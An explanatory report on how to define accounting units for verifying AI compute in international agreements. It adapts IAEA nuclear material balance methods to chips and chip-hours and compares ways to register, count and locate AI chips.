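# Choosing the accounting unit for AI compute: chips, racks, data halls, campuses and cloud regions

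## What is an accounting unit, and what must one for AI compute do?

An accounting unit for AI compute is a defined set of hardware. A party to an agreement declares the computing power it holds and uses in each unit, and a verifier checks the declaration. The unit could be as small as one chip or as large as a cloud provider's service area around a city. An agreement to limit or monitor AI development would need such units because a declared amount of computing power means little until both sides know which hardware it covers and for how long.

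Agreements of this kind are still mostly proposals. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that countries can take on shared AI safety commitments with more confidence when they can check on one another, and that this could widen what China and the United States can agree on. Checking requires accounts, which need a defined boundary. Nuclear inspectors settled a similar boundary problem half a century ago with the material balance area, an area for which they can determine the stock inside and every transfer in or out. It is the obvious standard for a compute unit, though not all of it applies to compute.

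### FLOP, training and inference

"Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power. The basic measure is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed.

AI developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns from data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of AI development, with the amount of compute depending on the number of weights, the volume of data and how often the developer reuses the data. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A popular service can keep many chips busy with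 inference, but each request is separate and needs relatively few of them. A training run is a single job whose chips must keep exchanging results for weeks or months.

The size of the job is what calls for thousands of specialised chips. The Nvidia H100, a data-center processor that serves as a common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Real workloads fall short of the peak because chips wait for data and for each other. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilization. At 40% utilization, one H100 running for one hour (a chip-hour) delivers

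0.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3,600 s = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs have already exceeded, would then take about 69 million chip-hours. That is about 7,900 years on one H100, or 29 days on 100,000 of them.

The reference campus is a hypothetical site of that size, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent expresses any chip's capacity as a multiple of one H100. Each draws 1.4 kW of IT power, which covers the chip and its share of the servers and network but not cooling, so the site's IT load is 140 MW. The campus provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, or about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP at the peak speed and utilization above. These assumptions are round numbers, and utilization is the least certain of them. At 30% utilization, the same month yields only 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

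### Why a verifier would want accounts

Suppose a rule lets the owner of this campus run existing models but forbids large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a proposed agreement roughly like this, in which the parties first locate the chips and then check that they do only permitted work. A visitor could not tell which kind of work the chips were doing by looking at the racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting as a way to solve this problem. The operator demonstrates what its chips did, adds up the verified uses and compares the total with the most computation the chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a forbidden run, the operator has shown that no such run took place there.

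The comparison only works for a definite set of chips. If the operator moves 5,000 chips from the campus to an unlisted warehouse and records plausible but false idle time for them, those chips can deliver 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, well over half of a 10^26 FLOP run. The operator could also leave every chip in place and use some for undeclared work. Both are forms of diversion, and an accounting unit has to help guard against both, so it needs one set of books for chips and another for chip-hours. Neither set covers chips that never entered a declared unit. Finding those is a separate task that relies on export records, satellite images and intelligence services.

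### Five candidate boundaries

| Unit | What it is | Chips, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | One AI processor with its own serial number | 1 |
| Rack or pod | A cabinet of servers, or a larger group of chips joined by very fast links | Tens in a rack, up to thousands in a pod |
| Data hall or building | A room of racks with shared power and cooling, or the building around several such rooms | Thousands to tens of thousands |
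| Campus | Buildings on one site, usually with a common grid connection | Tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands |
| Cloud region | A provider's named service area, divided into availability zones | From thousands to hundreds of thousands |

The ranges are rough, but power gives a check on them. At 1.4 kW per chip, a hall with 10 MW of IT power can power about 7,000 chips, and a campus with 1 GW can power about 700,000.

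Pods and the newest racks belong in the same category because both can form a scale-up domain, a group of chips connected by links much faster than the ordinary data-center network. Google builds pods from its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Nvidia sells whole racks that work in a similar way.

Chips are housed in racks, racks in data halls, and data halls on campuses. A cloud region is a commercial category rather than a physical one. It contains several availability zones, a zone may contain several buildings, and a campus with several tenants may host parts of more than one provider's region.

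### The material balance area

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty between states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. Paragraph 110 defines a material balance area as an area, in or outside a facility, where the quantity of nuclear material in each transfer in or out can be determined. It must also be possible to determine the physical inventory inside the area when necessary, using specified procedures. With both measurements, the agency can draw up a material balance.

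The IAEA (2022) gives the balance equation in its *Safeguards Glossary*:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of increases, Y is the sum of decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The book inventory, PB + X − Y, is what ought to be there. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the book inventory and PE. Under INFCIRC/153, the technical conclusion of the agency's verification is the MUF for each area, with its limits of accuracy.

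The equation works for chips without changes. Suppose the reference campus starts a quarter with 100,000 chips, receives 4,000 and sends away 1,500 for repair or scrap. The books then show 102,500 chips, so if a full count finds 102,460, 40 are missing. Forty H100s running for a year could deliver about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1/200 of a 10^26 FLOP training run, so the missing chips alone would not be enough to train a frontier model in secret.

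The IAEA distinguishes areas that hold countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, from areas that handle powders and liquids in bulk. Some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal in a bulk area because no one can measure a powder perfectly, but MUF should be zero in an item area. Any other figure there indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Chips are items, so their stock accounts can aim for a stricter standard than a plutonium plant can reach.

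The unit's boundary also determines what the operator has to report. Under the rules in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), material that crosses an area's boundary is reported as an inventory change, but movements inside the area are not reported. If the same rules applied to compute, a campus-sized unit would let the operator move chips between buildings without reporting it, while a rack-sized unit would require the operator to record each such move.

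INFCIRC/153 does not fix a size for the area. Paragraph 46(b) gives the agency four criteria for drawing it, and the list is open-ended.

The first criterion relates the size of the area to the accuracy of the balance, because in a large enough area ordinary measurement error could hide the theft of a bomb's worth of material. According to the IAEA's table of expected uncertainties, a plutonium reprocessing plant can close its balance to about 1%. For 1,000 kg of plutonium, that uncertainty is 10 kg, which is more than the 8 kg the agency treats as a significant quantity for weapons purposes. For 100 kg, it is only 1 kg.

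Under the second, the agency should use containment and surveillance, meaning walls, seals, cameras and the like, to make sure that the flow measurements are complete. If a store has four doors and inspectors have sealed three, they can concentrate on the fourth.

The third lets the agency merge several areas, at one facility or at distinct sites, into a single area for its own accounts if this is consistent with its verification requirements. Most facilities form one area, and a state may gather many small holdings into one "catch-all" area. But for a fuel fabrication plant, the IAEA's handbook suggests three areas: the feed store, the process and the product store. Keeping the large, countable stocks in separate areas makes a measurement error or a loss in the process area easier to see.

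The fourth allows a state to request a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. The balance then covers what enters and leaves that step but not what happens inside it, which would clearly appeal to AI companies.

### Where the comparison with uranium stops

Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to what they call the compute-uranium analogy. Mining and enrichment turn uranium ore into reactor fuel or weapons material, just as fabrication turns raw materials into chips, which are then used to train a model. Both processes are expensive and slow, can be monitored, and yield products with peaceful and harmful uses.

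The paper also explains where its comparison with uranium is inexact, and one of these qualifications matters a good deal for accounting. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, and a data center corresponds to an enrichment plant. An inspector who has counted every chip is therefore like one who has counted every centrifuge without weighing any uranium. The inspector knows the machines' capacity but not what they produced. The inspector also can't weigh the product instead, because computation, unlike uranium, is not conserved.

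Two further differences between AI compute and nuclear material make the boundary harder to monitor. Sastry and colleagues point out that nuclear inspection relies heavily on radioactivity, which chips lack, so a chip is harder to detect at a border crossing. They also note that publicly releasing a trained model's weights would let others use the model without paying to train it. A campus's most valuable product can therefore leave over a network cable while every chip stays where the accounts record it. An operator can also stop a job in one building and restart it in another within hours, whereas uranium has to travel by pipe or truck.

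### Five tests for a compute unit

Most of the requirements for a compute unit come from paragraph 110 and the four criteria, and the rest come from the mobility of computing work. A unit that fails either of the first two tests below is not a material balance area. A unit can meet the other three to varying degrees.

1. Can the verifier see arrivals and departures? The transfers in question are deliveries, returns for repair, scrapping and moves to other sites. Few entrances help, and so do second records: in nuclear accounts both the shipping and the receiving area book a transfer, so that an omission by one shows up against the other.

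2. Can the verifier count the stock? *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and review the inventory of each rack. Sampling finds large gaps more easily than small ones. If 40 of the 102,500 chips in the example were missing, a sample of 1,000 serial numbers from the books would include at least one of them only about a third of the time. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to look for about 7,400.

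3. Does the boundary stay put? Under INFCIRC/153, a state must submit design information on relevant changes to a facility early enough for the agency to adjust its procedures. That works because walls and pipes take time to move. If an operator can redraw a unit by editing a configuration or renaming a service, chips can pass from one account to another without leaving their racks, and a comparison between two counts no longer means much.

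4. Does the unit enclose the activity of concern? A rack of 72 H100s would need about 110 years for a 10^26 run, so a run of that size necessarily spreads over many racks, and no single rack's account would reveal it. The reference campus could finish it in a month. Yet even a campus may be too small. Sastry and colleagues use the word "cluster" for any amount of compute that can work as a single system, including one whose parts are geographically scattered, and a training run follows the cluster wherever it extends.

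5. What does declaring it reveal? INFCIRC/153 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs, obliges it to protect commercial secrets and lets a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises for inspectors to read there. An hourly record for every chip could give a competitor the scale and timetable of a developer's next model. A monthly total for a campus gives away far less, but it also leaves the verifier with far less to check.

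## What replaces "material unaccounted for" when computation is not conserved?

For AI compute, the closest equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) is the number of a unit's available chip-hours that the verifier could not confirm as either declared work or idle time. The verifier calculates this number by subtraction, much as the IAEA calculates MUF. But missing uranium still exists somewhere, whereas computing can't be measured after it ends. The subtraction also relies partly on an estimate of how efficiently the chips worked, and errors in that estimate can matter more than the choice of unit.

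### Chips, chip-hours and electricity

The IAEA's balance equation works for a stock of chips because chips persist. chip-hours expire, so the reference campus cannot carry any of its 72 million a month over to the next. They only set a ceiling on the month's work, which is 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP if every chip ran at its peak speed throughout. The results of that work can be kept, because developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model, and can resume training from one months later. A few hidden chip-hours each month can therefore add up to one large run.

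Energy is conserved, so a trusted meter can reliably measure the electricity that entered a rack, but many different computations can use the same amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Power monitoring alone also cannot determine how much computation took place, because the energy used per operation depends on things the operator controls, such as the number format and the chip's voltage.

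Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading would fail to rule out even if the meter were perfect, as a fraction of what the machine could do at its peak speed in the declared number format. On Nvidia A100 chips the bound was 1.16 in the worst case, which is above 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to draw the same energy as honest work hid at least 0.41. The bound fell to 0.059 only when the verifier had considerable other help, such as the ability to re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. If 0.059 also applied to the reference campus, a month of power readings would still leave room for 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations. Watching for longer would not reduce the fraction much, because it averages out random noise in the meter but doesn't resolve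 uncertainty about the energy used per operation.

A verifier could try to count things other than chips and electricity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare six resources by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up.

| Resource | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (high-end AI chips) | Relatively | Relatively large |
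| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Verification is less intrusive when a resource has few other uses, because inspectors can leave unrelated activities alone, and when it is bulky, because they don't have to search every laptop for it. Compute is the only resource in the table that does well on both counts. Electricity has a large footprint but too many other uses, so it works better as a check on the compute accounts than as a substitute for them.

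### Drawing up the balance

A cloud provider can already estimate how much compute a customer has used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the formula as peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators, and has the provider check the sum of all jobs against the accelerator-hours it billed. Compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues define it, also sets those uses against everything the chips supplied. In chip-hours, the balance is

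available chip-hours = verified work + verified idle time + unexplained chip-hours.

The left-hand side comes from the stock account. The verifier multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period and adjusts for chips that arrive or leave during it. A broken chip that stays in its rack needs no adjustment because it can be recorded as idle.

The operator then declares what the chips did. For a training run, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry with the checkpoints, data, settings and random seeds that someone else would need to repeat the run. The verifier repeats small segments in a computing center that both sides trust not to leak, and checks that the results match the operator's checkpoints. This needs far less compute than the original run. It establishes that the declared work happened, and the verifier can count the operations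 from the model and the data. The verifier still has to convert operations into chip-hours, because the check does not show how long the work kept the chips busy.

Idle time also needs proof, because an operator could otherwise record a secret job as idle time. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras to reveal interference. A stricter approach is to switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the treaty as requiring operators to power down hardware that inspectors cannot otherwise verify, and inspectors to keep checking that it stays off.

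Suppose that after all this the reference campus has the following account for the month, in millions of chip-hours:

72.0 available = 62.0 verified work + 6.4 verified idle + 3.6 unexplained.

The unexplained part is 5% of the total. At 40% utilization it could have delivered about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a nineteenth of a 10^26 FLOP run.

Some unexplained time is normal, because jobs crash, engineers run tests that nobody records properly, and thousands of chips may wait while a technician replaces one. In the IAEA handbook, MUF is an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, not in itself a sign of diversion. Unexplained chip-hours should be interpreted the same way, but the real figure may be larger than the recorded one.

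### Three ways to estimate the work

Baker and colleagues describe three options for the conversion, all using sensors outside the chip. These options require two measures of utilization. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts each operation the model requires once, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip executes, including repeats.

Option A assumes that the operator ran the declared work efficiently:

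chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × MFU).

The verifier counts the active chip-hours and uses high estimates of both peak speed and MFU, because a low estimate would credit verified work with more chip-hours than it used. Suppose the 62 million chip-hours of verified work include a training run of 5.76 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 has a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so at an assumed MFU of 40% the run would take 40 million chip-hours. If the operator actually achieved 45%, the run took only 35.6 million. The other 4.4 million would be counted as verified but would be free for secret work. At the same efficiency, they could deliver 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the whole unexplained entry.

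If the operator achieved only 36% utilization, the run took 44.4 million chip-hours, and even an honest operator's account would show a gap of 4.4 million chip-hours. By estimating utilization high, the verifier accepts more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing hidden work. This can be hard on honest operators, since utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, hardware and software. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the best MFU achievable in practice from results on similar clusters, and giving operators technical help to reach it.

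A verifier can sometimes detect that an estimate is too low. If a campus ran every chip at 45% all month and declared all the work, the 40% estimate would imply that the work took 81 million chip-hours when only 72 million were available, so the verifier would know the estimate was wrong. MUF can be negative for similar reasons. A cheating operator would avoid revealing the error by declaring less work.

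Option B works in operations rather than chip-hours. The verifier estimates the total from power measurements:

total hardware FLOP = ∫ power × FLOP per joule dt.

The declared work then explains

hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × (HFU ÷ MFU).

Here the verifier estimates the ratio on the low side, and 1 is the most cautious value. The weak point is the FLOP-per-joule figure, because of the effects that Kimpson and colleagues measured. Baker and colleagues suggest that a power reading may only yield a list of possible operation counts, such as one for a certain way of training and another for inference. The operator could then claim the smallest count for each server while doing more work. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting combinations of claims that would waste capacity, but this requires a good list for every workload.

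Option C dispenses with the conversion. The verifier works out what physical signature a verified workload ought to have, for example its pattern of power draw or network traffic over time, and counts the chip-hours that match:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the expected signature.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried something close to this on a single Nvidia H200 running a small language model. The detector learned only from recordings of the declared work. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson inserted between periods of declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate estimated from one alarm is very uncertain.

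A bigger worry is that the reference recording could itself contain training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, detection of one run, in which training and inference shared the chip, fell to zero. The detector raised no extra alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have had no warning. The test also didn't include an operator who tunes the hidden work against the detector. Baker and colleagues consider it an open question whether someone could fit a workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature.

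Options A and C complement each other, because an operator who beats the assumed MFU has probably changed the software, which may alter the signature. Options A and B are harder to combine for training, because efficient training often involves repeated operations and the most cautious form of option B assumes there are none.

### Repeated operations

Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions from a batch of data, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again when needed, which is called recomputation. The chip uses energy to repeat these operations, but the model's FLOP count includes them only once.

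*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration is truthful, but it omits a third of the hardware's operations. With a cautious ratio of 1, option B would leave 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained and cast suspicion on an honest operator. If the verifier accepts a ratio of 1.5, another operator could declare the same run, train without any recomputation and spend the 5 × 10^24 FLOP on something else. This amount happens to be almost the same as the 5% gap in the campus account.

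As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so repeating the entire forward pass once adds about a third to the total. A claimed ratio of 1.5 would need further explanation. The verifier could also cap the ratio by agreement. Baker and colleagues consider a complete ban on recomputation possible but expensive for training. Inference has no backward pass and normally no recomputation, so option B is easier to apply there.

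Option A has the same problem in another form. An operator who recomputes heavily has a low MFU, so the assumed MFU has to be low enough to allow for this. If the operator later finds a way to save memory, the run will finish sooner, and the operator could use the saved chip-hours for undeclared work.

Some proposals would avoid the estimates by counting operations inside the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that observes the chip's traffic and some of its internal state. These processors could sign their counts and combine them into a single statement, such as that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds a way to follow work from chip to chip, in which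 the count for any output includes the operations of every other chip that supplied data for it. Data of unknown origin would also be logged, because an operator could otherwise bring in the results of an earlier job as training data and leave that job's FLOP out of the count. No such enclosure is in use yet, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

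*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes its evidence from the data center's boundary instead. The verifier records a timestamped hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic in and out, and the operator must later show that the declared workloads correspond to that traffic. This lets the verifier check declarations, but it doesn't cover undeclared data centers.

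A limit on network bandwidth can also make part of the accounting unnecessary. If a group of chips has too little external bandwidth to join a large training run, it can't join one no matter how efficiently the chips work or how much they recompute.

### Does a smaller unit make the error smaller?

A rack of 72 chips has 51,840 chip-hours in the month. If 5% are unexplained, the gap is 2,592 chip-hours, or about 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP. This is far smaller than the campus-wide gap of 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the campus has 1,389 such racks, and the operator could use the gaps in all of them.

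What the racks add up to depends on the kind of error. Suppose first that the 5% is a typical random error, which makes the estimate too high in one rack and too low in the next. Independent errors partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of the number of racks:

3.7 × 10^21 × √1,389 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is 0.13% of the campus's monthly output. If the error is systematic and has the same sign and size everywhere, nothing cancels:

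3.7 × 10^21 × 1,389 ≈ 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is the campus figure again. Between the two extremes, if the errors of any two racks have a correlation ρ, the combined error is

rack error × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]), with n = 1,389.

A correlation of 0.01 raises the total from 1.4 × 10^23 to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 1.6 × 10^24. With so many racks, even a weak common cause contributes more to the total than the independent part does.

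Most of the large errors in compute accounting have common causes. Racks that work on the same training run share its software, and the verifier applies the same assumed MFU, recomputation allowance and energy per operation to all of them. Weather can also cause shared errors. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when it trained its Llama 3 model, and a warm afternoon affects every rack in a building. Noise in individual meters and small errors in recorded start times are closer to independent, but they are not the main difficulty. The IAEA handbook asks nuclear plants to estimate random and systematic errors separately, and compute accounts would need the same separation.

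Smaller units do help show where the unexplained time is. If an operator gives 5,000 chips entirely to a secret project, the campus account has a 5% gap that may look ordinary, but the rack accounts show about 70 racks with no verified work. To avoid leaving whole racks unexplained, the operator would have to take a little time from every rack and put up with constant switching. If the rack errors really were independent, the verifier could still detect this in the total, even though no single rack looked odd, because a 5% loss in every rack would add up to 37 times the random error expected in the total.

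Finer metering can also remove some errors. A meter for a whole building includes the power used by cooling, network equipment and ordinary processors, so the verifier has to estimate their share and subtract it. Measuring the AI chips alone avoids that estimate, but Baker and colleagues warn that it may mean redesigning servers and installing a device for each of thousands of chips.

Smaller accounting units do not reduce the error from a wrong assumption that applies to all of them. If the verifier assumes an MFU of 40% and the operator achieves 45%, the total hidden capacity is the same whether there is one account or 1,389. To reduce it, the verifier needs better evidence about the workload.

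### Is there a significant quantity of compute?

A gap in the accounts can only be judged against the amount that would matter. The IAEA pairs its significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium with a detection time based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, about a month for separated plutonium. Both numbers have some basis in physics and engineering.

Baker and colleagues choose not to name a comparable quantity of compute because they see no point at which the danger suddenly begins. A slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, and a slightly smaller training run usually produces a slightly worse model. They instead give a rough scope of thousands of AI chips used for several months. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set no threshold and the others set thresholds ranging from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP.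 Koopmanschap and Barten also think the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, so any agreed threshold would need regular revision.

The parties could still negotiate a quantity and use it to decide how accurate the accounts must be. The table shows how long the reference campus would take to accumulate three possible quantities from its unexplained chip-hours alone, at 40% utilization.

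| Agreed quantity | 5% unexplained | 1% unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 6 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 58 days | 9.5 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 19 months | 8 years |

With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, monthly accounts and a 5% gap would give the verifier ample time. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the operator could pass it several times before the first monthly account closed. More frequent checks would help, but Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checking rises roughly in proportion to its frequency. They also see little value in gaining a few hours when governments will need days to deliberate.

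Unaccounted compute must be added up across months, because a checkpoint carries training progress from one month to the next. The IAEA handbook advises state authorities to pay special attention to cumulative material unaccounted for (MUF), and the advice suits compute even better. On the reference campus, a systematic gap of 5% amounts to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP over twelve months. Independent monthly errors of the same size would partly cancel, leaving about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

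The quantity also has to apply to everything one party controls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each performed like an H100, 5% of them could deliver about 10^27 FLOP in a month. An agreed limit of 10^26 FLOP a year would allow about 8% of the reference campus's compute to go unexplained, but only 0.8% for a party with ten such campuses. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the shares would be 0.8% and 0.08%. An error of one percentage point in the assumed MFU, 41% instead of 40%, shifts the accounts by 2.5%, which is more than all but the first of these shares.

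## Can compute be accounted for chip by chip?

A register can account for AI chips one by one if its purpose is to record who holds each chip and where. This is item accounting, which nuclear inspectors use for things they can count and identify, such as fuel assemblies. A single chip would make a poor material balance area because it contains no stock to balance. It works better as an entry in the accounts of something larger, such as a building or campus. Each entry has to correspond to a real chip, and most ways of cheating the register break that correspondence.

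### What the register would record

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a registry that records each chip's unique identifier, the company that bought it, and the place or country where it is deployed. Accounts would also need the maker, every later shipper and receiver, the dates, and whether the chip is in use, in storage, in transit or scrapped. They need separate fields for the owner of the chips and the owner of the building. A law-firm advisory on Mondaq warns data-center operators that they may be liable for restricted chips their tenants bring in, and should therefore know which chips they host, who owns them and who uses them.

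A chip can be identified by a serial number on its label or by a secret cryptographic key inside it. Anyone can read the serial number, and a forger can copy it. To check the key, a verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the verifier compares the signature with the maker's records. This check, called attestation, works only when the chip has power.

The size of the register shouldn't be an obstacle. A register of the estimated 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide would have far fewer entries than the ones mobile networks use to block stolen phones, which IAPS cites as a precedent. But unlike a phone, a cluster of AI chips can be useful without any outside connection, so a register won't necessarily reveal missing chips when someone uses them.

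Arms control has a closer precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, declared the number, types and locations of their treaty-limited weapons. Each side then checked the other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. A chip register for a US-China agreement would similarly have to include chipmakers on both sides. A list of American exports would leave out the chips Huawei makes in China and the American chips that stay in the United States.

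### Matching both ends of a transfer

When a chip changes hands, the shipper reports its serial number and destination, and the receiver reports its arrival. The register compares the two reports. Because chips are countable, the reports should match exactly after the shipment arrives. If the reference campus reports 3,970 arrivals from a shipment of 4,000, the register can list the other 30 chips and name the last company that reported having them. Comparing serial numbers also reveals when one chip has been swapped for another, leaving the total unchanged, and when two sites claim to hold the same chip.

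Counting compute chip by chip is difficult because it requires reports from everyone in the supply chain. Customers may buy from Nvidia, server builders, distributors or resellers. There are only a few large distributors but many small resellers around the world. Chips may also make several trips for testing before delivery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, an account of research by the American non-profit C4ADS. The same research found high-value shipments whose records gave no weight, insurance or freight cost.

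The US government has only part of the information needed for matching. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, holds licence applications and export filings, which show cumulative shipments but not what a data center has today. BIS required inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centers in one approval programme, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the programme (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would supply most of the missing records.

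Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, may have the kind of gap that matching could reveal. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests the company's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported from Nvidia. Megaspeed says it complies with export control laws, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A register would have required the importer to give each chip's location, and an inspector could have checked it in person.

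Someone has to check in person that the chips are there, because matching records only reveals losses between a sender and a receiver who both report truthfully. A front company can confirm every serial number and then send the chips elsewhere.

### Ways to check the entries

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares six ways to verify where chips are.

| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Access required |
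|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Follows a sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and receiving logs | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Reads serial numbers in the data center and compares them with the records | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Views the site through cameras installed there | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Directed video walkthrough | Tells staff with a camera where to go and what to show | Medium | Relatively invasive |
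| Random return request | Tells the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location | Times a chip's replies to servers in known places | High | Not invasive |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates a method "high" if it is difficult to evade even for well-resourced groups with links to a state, "medium" if a sophisticated adversary has ways around it, and "low" if a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. The ratings are based on the authors' judgement, not tests. Only on-site inspection is fully established. Return requests and delay-based location are new to export control.

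Document tracing gets the lowest rating because companies can forge papers and use complicated ownership to hide who controls them. It is still useful for checking that an American company isn't selling directly to a forbidden customer.

Video inspection avoids the cost of travel, but an operator might replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. The paper suggests placing each fixed camera in view of another, giving each a cryptographic identity and adding laser scanners, so a forger would have to fool several systems at once. In a video walkthrough, the auditor can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Either method could work for spot checks, but reading thousands of serial numbers through a camera would be slow.

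A return request asks the owner to send a chip to, for example, a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country. Someone could fly a chip in from a neighbouring country in that time, so the paper also suggests requiring an established courier. Even then, a returned chip could have come from any building in the country, so the method tests a national account much better than a campus account.

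Researchers disagree about how secure return requests are. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose team assessed five kinds of check. The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based location met all four requirements. Mail-in inspections, which closely resemble return requests, were not secure enough. An owner could, for example, move a missing chip's identifier to another chip and send that one instead. A verifier who powers up the returned chip and checks its key would be harder to fool.

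The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based location in any scenario. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

Delay-based location combines attestation with a stopwatch. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

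D = 200 × T,

where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, or half the round trip. Several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

Suppose a landmark server is in Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. If a chip replies with a round-trip time of 0.8 milliseconds, it is at most 80 km away and so can't be in Kaliningrad. If the round trip takes 3 milliseconds, the limit is 300 km, and the chip could be in either city. A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little, because an operator can always delay a reply but can't send one faster than physics allows.

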